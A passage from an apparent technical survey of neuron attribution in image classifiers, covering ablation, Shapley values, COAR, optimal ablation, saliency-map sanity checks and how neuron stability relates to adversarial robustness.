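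The names given to neurons are less certain than the effects of removing them, because removal can show that the network depends on a neuron without showing what the neuron responds to. The "airplane" neuron distinguished photographs of aeroplanes from other photographs with 85.6% accuracy, but the region where it was most active overlapped with the aeroplanes in only 9% of their combined area.

### Backups

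Removing one neuron measures only the part of its contribution that the other neurons cannot replace. Suppose the score is $\max(A,B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the score at 1. Single removals therefore give both neurons an influence of 0, although removing them together lowers the score to 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result. We start with no neurons, add them one at a time, and credit each with the increase it brings. We then average each neuron's credit over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B is added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half.

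One half is a sensible answer here, but it is also the answer in quite different situations:

| Score | Fall when one neuron is removed | Fall when both are removed | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (A + B)/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| min(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The neurons are interchangeable in the first row, independent in the second, and useless without each other in the third. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first case, with two identical models in place of neurons, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. An analyst needs both the Shapley value and the effect of a single removal, because the difference between them distinguishes the three cases.

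*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup components by comparing the effect of removing a component from the intact network with the effect of removing it when another is already missing. For neuron A in the first row, the two effects are 0 and 1. In GPT-2-small, a language model, ranking components by this comparison scored 0.94 to 0.97 at recovering backups, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for ranking them by single removals.

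### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to whole image classifiers. Let $N$ be the set of all filters and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ work normally. The value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

Each term is the change in $V$ when filter $i$ is added to one subset of the other filters, and the binomial coefficient gives every subset size the same total weight. Shapley values are the only way to divide the performance among the filters so that a filter that never makes a difference gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and, when $V$ is a sum of several measures, each filter's value is the sum of its values for those measures.

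Inception-v3, the larger of their two networks, has 17,216 filters, far too many for an exact calculation. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values as follows:

1. Put the filters in a random order and remove them one after another, replacing each filter's output with its average over a set of photographs. The drop in performance at each step is one sample of that filter's value.
2. Stop once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining drops as zero.
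3. Repeat with new orders. After each round, work out a confidence interval for every filter, and keep sampling only those that might or might not belong in the top 100.

The last two steps each reduced the computation by about 90%. On the smaller network, the estimates made with step 3 ranked the filters in almost the same order as plain sampling did.

Removing the top 10 filters of Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, twice as many had to be removed for a similar drop in accuracy. These tests are direct evidence that the network depends on the top filters as a group, because they remove those filters together.

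Many of the top filters were in the early layers and detected features such as colour or vertical stripes. Damaging such general detectors harms the recognition of almost everything, so it does not explain why one photograph got its label. Ghorbani and Zou therefore also calculated values for single classes, after excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 8%, compared with 40% when they chose the filters by conductance.

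Filters can also have negative Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou found the filters that most harmed a gender classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Removing them raised accuracy on the faces of Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses Shapley values to rank neurons and choose which to keep when a network's capacity is limited.

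### Scores for one photograph

Most of these tests measure accuracy over many photographs. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, scored filters for individual photographs with a method called COAR. They removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, recorded the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin from which filters remained, and used each filter's coefficient as its score.

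On new random removals, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Adding up the effects of single removals gave 0.34, and conductance did worse. Conductance's higher correlation of 0.79 in the earlier test came from removing each of ten top filters on its own, while Shah and colleagues removed 1,136 filters at a time.

In the $\max(A,B)$ example, COAR would give each neuron a score of about 0.05, because removing A matters only when B is also missing, which happens 5% of the time. Single removal gives 0 because it leaves all the other neurons in place, and the Shapley value gives 0.5 because it averages over all proportions of other neurons removed, from 0 to 1. All three scores are correct, each for a different amount of removal in the rest of the network.

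The scores are precise enough to use for changing individual decisions. Shah and colleagues removed three filters to correct the network's label for a photograph of a ballpoint pen, which it had labelled "keyboard", without changing its average margin on other photographs. They also trained a smaller network on photographs in which half of the aeroplanes carried a planted blue square. Adding the square to test photographs cut accuracy from 89% to 37%, and removing 25 filters restored it to 84%. They found these filters by comparing ten photographs with and without the square, so the method located the feature's effect inside the network only because they already knew about the feature.

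Melander and colleagues used gradients to find groups of neurons that act together. Their method, contribution decomposition, starts by calculating every channel's contribution to the top class score of ResNet-50, with integrated gradients in ten steps. Doing this for 50,000 photographs gives a large table of channels by photographs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each photograph's contributions $c$ from a few recurring patterns, or modes:

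$$\hat c = D z$$

Each column of $D$ is one mode, a fixed set of weights over the channels. The entries of $z$ are the strengths of the modes, and most are zero. The reconstruction accounted for 85% of the variance on average.

In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Modes computed from contributions also matched object classes better than modes computed the same way from activations, especially in the middle layers. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected the others. Across all 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer channels when the channels were chosen by contribution rather than activation.

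Melander and colleagues describe a contribution as "a direct causal measure", which seems too strong for integrated gradients, since calculating them doesn't involve changing any neuron individually. The removals provide the causal evidence. Melander and colleagues compared contributions only with activations, so how the modes would perform against Shapley values or COAR is unknown.

### What replaces a removed neuron

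"Removing" a neuron means replacing its value with another, usually zero, its average, or its value on another randomly chosen input. The choice can determine how much influence we measure. In the three-neuron example, replacing the constant neuron C with zero lowers the score by 10 points, but replacing it with its average doesn't change the score.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. *Deletion* takes away information that the network was using. *Spoofing* adds false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one, or as a combination that never came up in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with whichever constant $a^*$ does the least damage:

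$$a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;a)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the difference between them. For the typical component of GPT-2-small on a test with names in sentences, the damage under the best constant was only 11% of the damage under zero and 33% of the damage under the average. Most of what the standard methods measured there was therefore spoofing.

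Ghorbani and Zou replaced a removed neuron's output with its average because this preserves the usual strength of the signal, but Morcos and colleagues found that the average did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. This may be because many neurons are off for most photographs. If a neuron is at 0 for nine photographs in ten and at 10 for the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

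Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much a ranking of connections by influence depends on what replaces the removed signal. The study used a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection, few enough to remove each in turn. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the model, replacing the signal with zero, an average from other stimuli, or the signal from a different task. On average, only about six classes were in the top 20 under all three replacements.

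Dhawan also tested a gradient-based estimate of these effects. When the estimate and the actual removal both used an average as the replacement, their rank correlation was 0.87. When the estimate assumed zero instead, the correlation fell to 0.13. These results come from connections in a fly model, so the figures for channels in an image classifier could be quite different. Still, a published ranking means little if it does not specify the replacement.

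A score is causal if it gives the effect of a change that somebody could make to the neuron. By that standard, the measures differ as follows:

| Measure | The change whose effect it gives |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient or distributional influence | A very small change in the activation, on one image or averaged over many |
| Single removal | Replacing one neuron with a stated value while all the others work normally |
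| COAR | Removing one neuron when a random 5% of the others are also missing |
| Neuron Shapley | Replacing one neuron with its average, over random sets of other neurons already replaced |
| Conductance and contributions | None for the neuron alone; a share of the change in output as the whole image fades in |
| Weight size, activation, activation precision, activation-output correlation | None |

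*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) ranks neurons by the strongest correlation, linear or curved, between their activation maps and the class score over hundreds of photographs. This uses the whole map instead of reducing it to one number, but a neuron can still correlate with the score because both depend on the same input, not because the neuron influences the score. Casacuberta and colleagues decided against removing neurons because it took too much computation.

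Computation time is a reasonable concern with thousands of neurons, and a score that is quick to compute can at least narrow the search. Even with the wrong replacement, Dhawan's estimates placed about half of the 20 most important connections in their top 20. An analyst could use gradients to draw up a generous shortlist, then remove those neurons, singly and together, on the photograph being explained.

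## Whether backward maps depend on what the network learned (2018–2025)

After ablation shows that a neuron matters, an analyst still has to find what in the photograph activated it. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi observed by eye that backward maps hardly change with the starting neuron, but they did not derive this result. In 2018, one group explained it mathematically, and another destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether the maps changed.

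### How random filters give back the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) start from a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All its weights are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $c$. Let $y_j$ be the patch of the image at position $j$, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that class $k$ gives to filter $i$ at position $j$. The class score is then

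$$f_k(x)=\sum_j\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_{ij,k}\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot y_j)$$

A backward map for this network is a sum of filters, each drawn at its own position. Guided backpropagation includes a filter only if it responded to the patch at that position and its class weight there is positive. One position therefore contributes

$$\sum_{i}\max(0,V_{ij,k})\;w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]$$

If we picture the patch and the filters as arrows, random filters point in all directions, but the ones that responded all lie on the same side as the patch. When we average them, their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points along the patch:

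$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

With enough filters, each position reproduces its own patch, and the overlapping patches add up to the image. The class weights only scale the result by the average of their positive parts, which is the same for every class. The map therefore shows the image whichever class we choose, even though the filters detect nothing in particular.

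The recovery is less exact than the theorem suggests. The average returns $y/\lVert y\rVert$, the patch scaled to a fixed length, and Nie and colleagues have to assume that all patches originally had the same length. Patches of a real photograph vary in length, so the map should look more like a copy of the photograph with the faint areas strengthened.

The gradient map keeps both positive and negative class weights, which cancel on average, so the map is noise. The deconvnet keeps only positive signals but includes filters whether or not they responded to the patch. The average of all the random filters is zero, so its map is noise too. Max pooling changes the deconvnet's result because its switches record which position in each pooling block had the largest activation. That activation is nearly always positive, so the switches exclude most of the filters that didn't respond to the patch.

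| Map in the random network | Filters included | Signals from above | Without max pooling | With max pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Those that responded | Positive and negative | Noise | Noise |
| Deconvnet | All | Positive only | Noise | Rough copy of the image |
| Guided backpropagation | Those that responded | Positive only | Copy of the image | Copy of the image |

The deconvnet's copy of the image stays rough no matter how many filters the network has. The deconvnet drops any filter response that wasn't the largest in its pooling block, and the switch still passes a signal through blocks where no filter responded. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

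The number of filters needed grows with the size of a filter. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most thousands of filters would keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit's "filter" is as large as the whole image, with about 150,000 weights. They confirmed the difference on a photograph of a tabby cat, where guided backpropagation produced an image of the cat from a random convolutional layer with 256 filters but noise from a fully connected layer with 4,096 units.

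They argue that in deeper random networks, the signal reaching the first layer from later layers still behaves like random weights, so the same averaging applies. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise.

Trained filters do not point in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges get no response and disappear from the map, and later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result *partial* image recovery. They also argue that the recovered part is the same for every class, because any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar histograms of incoming weights. This argument is weak because two units can have the same histogram but place their large weights on entirely different inputs, so the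 evidence for trained networks has to come from experiments.

### Two classes, a panda and a half-trained network

Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet maps. They conclude that the gradient map is sensitive to the class and the other two are not.

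The small distances are good evidence against guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, but the large distance is weaker evidence for the gradient map, because two noise patterns are also far apart. The gradient maps were far apart even in the random network, where the classes have no meaning.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet stayed almost the same. An analyst looking at either of these two maps would have had no hint that the classification had changed. However, the test used only one photograph and had no control. Gradient maps are so noisy that an alteration of the same size that left the classification unchanged might have changed them just as much.

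The most informative experiment for tracing neurons mixed trained and random layers. When Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the rest random, the maps from guided backpropagation lost more of the background with each trained convolutional layer. After the first layer of the fifth convolutional block (layer 11), further training made almost no difference. They then did the reverse and randomised a single layer of a fully trained network:

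| Layer with random weights | Map from guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Blurry |
| 5 | Clean, with much of the background |
| 11 | Clean, without the background |

Backward maps depend mainly on what the network's lower layers learned. Those layers determine which parts of the photograph can appear in the maps. The layers that turn these parts into a decision have little effect on the maps.

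### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They reasoned that a map cannot help to debug a network if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. Their main test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a photograph on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
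3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue to the bottom.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They ran the test on Inception-v3, divided into 17 blocks, and on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes. They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixel scores with and without their signs, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. In one version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time.

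The gradient map and Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed at the last convolutional layer, changed when the network's weights changed. Guided backpropagation maps seemed not to change, even when all the weights were random. For an X-ray of a hand, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate the patient's age and from a fully random network.

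Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own tests, the maps did not depend on the later layers, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' results on half-trained networks. This is still serious, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

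Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits them with showing that it fails. Sixt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found that its maps, too, did not depend on the later layers.

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. It did no better than chance on new images. Its gradient maps differed clearly from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation maps also changed but still marked most of the digit, so an analyst could easily have accepted them.

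They compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no network, and used a single random filter to show why edges appear in the maps. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. In an even area, the nine tend to be all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the gradient.

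Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel values. Its maps kept the outline of a bird through several blocks of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, so the method passes when signed scores are used. Sundararajan and Taly had raised this point in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the tests. The outline probably comes from the multiplication, since Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

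### Tasks in which the maps do change

A map that stays the same after the network's weights are randomized can still be correct. If a photograph contains one digit on a black background, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and a network with random weights may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task therefore biases the test.

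They designed three tasks in which a trained network should ignore something conspicuous. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Five kinds of object determined the label, and five others were distractions. The network reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

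In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks and highlighted the object that determined the label. They conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient map over guided backpropagation.

This fairly corrects the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but it does not show that the maps depend on the class. The network was never trained to identify the baboon, so its convolutional layers could have learned to discard baboons, and Nie and colleagues had already found that the maps reflect what those layers discard. A harder test would have trained one network to recognise both objects and compared its maps for "espresso" and "baboon". Yona and Greenfeld also show only example maps, without measuring how often the maps are correct.

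### Noise passes, and some similarity is correct

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the measurement itself. Several of them had a stake in the outcome because they had invented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of backward methods that includes versions which fail the test, but their arguments are sound.

SSIM compares two patches $A$ and $B$ by their covariance, their variances $v$ and their means $m$:

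$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)+\epsilon}{v_A+v_B+\epsilon}\cdot\frac{2\,m_A m_B+\delta}{m_A^2+m_B^2+\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small constants. If both maps are independent noise, their covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero, which the test counts as a perfect result. A method can thus improve its score by adding noise. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their success in the test may come from this.

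Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact, and these determine much of what a correct map should show. If the lower layers discard the surface of a lake, no upper layer, trained or random, can use it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of weak activations outweighs a group of strong ones under random weights. For two groups of equal size, with the strong one ten times as active and contributing positively, their formula gives about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights, randomising one layer may hardly change even the class scores.

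Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods, but they still accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect on a map. They also point out that guided backpropagation is better than the gradient map at finding regions that lower the class probability when blurred. A map can do this without depending on the class, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map of its outline is enough to locate it.

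Their criticism does not apply to comparisons that leave the network unchanged. Sixt and colleagues computed maps for the correct class and for a random class on the same trained network. For the methods that failed, SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest. Noise could explain some of the lower values, but it cannot make two maps nearly identical. The shared lower layers explain part of the similarity, and they are also why such maps do not distinguish between classes.

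Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of this criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. In its test, after the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomised, maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass every randomisation test and still be uninformative.

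### Rules that lead to a single direction

Sixt and colleagues also proved that one family of backward rules must lose information about the later layers. These rules pass a score, called relevance, down from each neuron to the neurons below it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(0,\,w_{ij}a_i)}{\sum_{m}\max(0,\,w_{mj}a_m)}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is an activation in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ above, and $R_j$ is the relevance of that unit. Passing relevance through many layers thus multiplies it by a series of matrices with no negative entries, one for each layer.

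A small example shows what this does. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two starting signals that have nothing in common, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones:

| Multiplications | First signal | Second signal | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
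| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each result is a combination of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it stays in the cone they span, and this cone narrows with every multiplication. In the limit, the product is a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the brightness of the map.

The theorem requires that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It covers deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, and the version of LRP that uses only positive contributions. It does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, because they keep the filters' negative weights and apply a ReLU to the signal between layers. For these two methods, Sixt and colleagues rely on measurements and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

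Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence by starting the backward pass from two random signals at a high layer and tracking the cosine similarity between them down through the network. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all but two of the modified backward rules, although one LRP setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. The two exceptions were a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

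Convolutional layers make the signals converge more slowly than fully connected layers do. A filter one pixel wide never mixes positions, so the signals can only converge separately at each position. Wider filters overlap, which spreads the effect across the image.

### Can the maps show the information a network used?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept most of these findings but interpret them differently. They argue that a backward map shows the input information the network used, not a score for each pixel, so its resemblance to the photograph is not a fault.

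Their theory covers guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, positive-only LRP and a related method called RectGrad, but not the deconvnet. All four discard some of the negative terms in the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues measure how closely a map $R$ follows the image $x$ by the cosine between them, which they call input alignment:

$$\alpha(R,x)=\frac{\langle R,x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

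They prove the recovery result of Nie and colleagues under the weaker condition that the random filters favour no direction. A second theorem shows that if the signal arriving at a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the map below it follows the image at least as closely as it would with random signals. Each layer thus helps to align the next, even when the upper layers have random weights.

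Some of their predictions held on VGG-16. Random weights drawn from a ring, which has no preferred direction, gave maps about as close to the image as bell-curve weights did, while weights drawn from a square did worse. They also deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory, which they take to predict no change. But deleting weights can easily produce columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and the assumptions of the rank-one theorem rule out both.

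If a backward map shows the information the network used, feeding the map back into the network should often give the same decision. Zheng and colleagues tested this with guided backpropagation on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They rescaled each map to look like an ordinary input, then compared the evidence for the chosen class from the photograph and from its map. The photographs fell into two groups, those whose maps gave nearly the same evidence and those whose maps did not. The network was right more often about the first group.

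This suggests that the maps keep features the network can recognise, at least for some photographs, but it does not show that they single out the features behind a decision. An ordinary edge drawing of the same photograph might work equally well, and Zheng and colleagues do not report that comparison. Photographs with one clear object would tend both to stay recognisable after the conversion and to be easy to classify, which could explain the link with accuracy.

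A more basic problem is that discarding negative signals can highlight regions that don't affect the class score. Suppose two nearly identical filters both respond, with an activation of 1, to a patch of paving and to a patch of sky. In the class score, both filters have a weight of +1 at the paving, but at the sky one has a weight of +2 and the other −2. The paving adds 2 to the score and the sky adds nothing, so covering the sky would not change the score. In the gradient map, the two signals at the sky cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the −2 and draws the sky as brightly as the paving.

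The sky in this example is information that reached the layer, and the map correctly shows it. To explain the decision, however, a map must separate what reached the layer from what changed the outcome. Under the new reading, these maps can still be useful for showing what information the lower layers preserve. For example, if a map has lost all the colour in a photograph, the network may have discarded colour early on. But a map that looks the same for "panda" and "busby" cannot explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

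### What carries over to a neuron in the middle

Lengerich and colleagues used the deconvnet on neurons in layers 3 to 9 of VGG-16, whereas most of the later results concern class scores. The backward pass from a neuron in layer 5 never enters layers 6 to 16, so randomising those layers from the top should not change its map or patches. The signal also bypasses the fully connected layers, where convergence is fastest.

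The image-recovery argument also applies to individual neurons. A neuron in VGG-16's second layer is a weighted sum of 64 first-layer filters at nine positions, so it is a small version of the class score in Nie and colleagues' theorem. With enough filters, its guided backpropagation map would approximate the 5 by 5 pixels in its receptive field. For the deconvnet, the theorem requires max pooling, which first affects neurons in layer 3.

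How much the choice of neuron still matters depends on the number of layers below it. We can estimate this for a network with random weights and many filters per layer. Two neurons at the same position start with unrelated signals, with a cosine of 0. At each layer the deconvnet sets the negative values to zero, which leaves both signals with a shared positive average, and the transposed filters then spread that shared part downwards. If the cosine is $\rho$ before such a step, it becomes

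$$\rho'=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

A signal from layer $n$ goes through $n-1$ of these steps on its way to the pixels:

| Starting layer | Cosine between the maps of two unrelated neurons |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 0.90 |

The calculation ignores how the pooling switches align the maps with the photograph, which should make the maps more alike. Training could push the values either way. The gradient map has no such step, so two unrelated neurons in a random network would keep unrelated gradient maps at any depth.

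By this estimate, a deconvnet map from layer 3 still gives a good deal of information about its neuron, while one from layer 9 mostly shows the contents of the receptive field. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this, though they did not test the deconvnet. They started backward passes from the strongest tenth of a layer's activations and from the weakest tenth of its positive activations, and measured how closely each map followed the image. The two sets of maps differed clearly when the passes started from low layers, but the difference disappeared in high layers.

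Neither the estimate nor this experiment compares single neurons in a trained network. An analyst can do so for any photograph by running one more backward pass for each of several other neurons active at the same position, then comparing their maps with the chosen neuron's inside the shared receptive field. If the maps match, the patch shows where the chosen neuron was active, but its content is not evidence of what the neuron detects.

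## Whether stability marks the features a network relies on (2019–2026)

Experiments with deliberately altered images have shown since 2019 that networks rely on features that tiny changes can destroy, as well as on stable ones. Lengerich and colleagues treated stability under slight image noise as a virtue when they ranked neurons by activation precision. This kind of stability is different from that of a map that looks the same for every neuron, which cannot explain any of them.

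### Steady neurons, robust features and stable explanations

Researchers use "stability" for at least three properties. In this section, a neuron is *steady* if random noise in the image barely changes its activation, which is what activation precision measures. A feature is *robust* if it still predicts the label after the most harmful small change possible to the image. (An image altered in this way to fool a network is called an adversarial example, and people usually can't see the alteration.) An explanation is *stable* if it stays nearly the same when the image barely changes.

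A neuron can have any two of these properties without the remaining one. Suppose pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, and a network must detect people. It has three neurons, each positive for photographs with a person and equally negative for the rest:

| Neuron | Value with a person | Typical change under random noise of 0.1 per pixel | Value after the worst change of 0.03 per pixel | Its gradient map under noise |
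| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint: the average of 10,000 pixels | 0.02 | 0.001 | −0.01 | Never changes |
| Spot: one pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | Never changes |
| Either: the larger of two averages, each over 10,000 pixels | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.37 | Jumps between two regions |

Faint is steady and has a stable explanation, but its feature is not robust, because darkening every pixel by 0.03 reverses its sign. Spot has a robust feature and a stable explanation, but it is not steady. Either is steady and has a robust feature, but its explanation is not stable. Its gradient map marks only the region with the higher average, and when the two averages are nearly equal, very slight noise can change which region that is.

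Random noise and deliberate changes have such different effects on Faint because random changes cancel out, while an attacker can push every pixel in the same direction. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w$,

$$\text{typical random change}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_p w_p^2},\qquad \text{worst change}=\epsilon\sum_p |w_p|$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed per pixel. With $N$ equal weights of $1/N$, these come to $\sigma/\sqrt N$ and $\epsilon$. Averaging more pixels, which raises a neuron's activation precision, therefore does nothing to protect it against the worst change.

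Real networks show the same gap. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a VGG-16 that classified 91.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.7% at the mildest level of a standard noise test, and to 20.6% when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

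### The case for steady neurons

Invisible noise contains no information about what is in a photograph. If it changes a neuron's activation as much as the difference between a person and an empty street does, later layers cannot separate the noise from a real signal. New photographs have their own sensor noise and compression errors, so a network that depended on such a neuron would probably do badly on them. This is a good reason to doubt that a very unstable neuron detects a general feature.

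Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, provide some of the best evidence for this view. They scored each neuron in the first stage of a ResNet-18 by how much its map $P(x)$ changed when they corrupted the image with noise, fog or blur:

$$\bar D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert P(x_i)-P(h(x_i))\rVert}{\lVert x_i-h(x_i)\rVert}$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the corrupted version of image $x_i$. They then set either the steadier or the less steady half of the neurons to zero and retrained only a final linear layer on clean images. Networks that kept the steadier half lost less accuracy when the test images were corrupted, and this advantage held across 15 kinds of corruption.

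This is causal evidence that steady neurons help a network cope with corruption, though a small loss of accuracy can also mean the network had less accuracy to lose. Yang and colleagues also built a training method that favours steady neurons in the first stage. On ResNet-50 it reduced a standard measure of error on corrupted images from 76.7 to 72.4, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 74.5%. They suggest the method may suppress features that help with clean images. A VGG-19 improved on both measures.

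They also found that the share of steady neurons shrinks with depth, so ranking neurons across the whole network would mostly select neurons from early layers. Lengerich and colleagues avoided this by ranking each layer separately.

### Training on features that people cannot see

The main evidence against equating robust features with useful ones comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

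$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A *non-robust feature*, in the sense that matters here, is useful but not robustly useful. Faint is an example. To find out whether such features are enough to classify real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on almost nothing else:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
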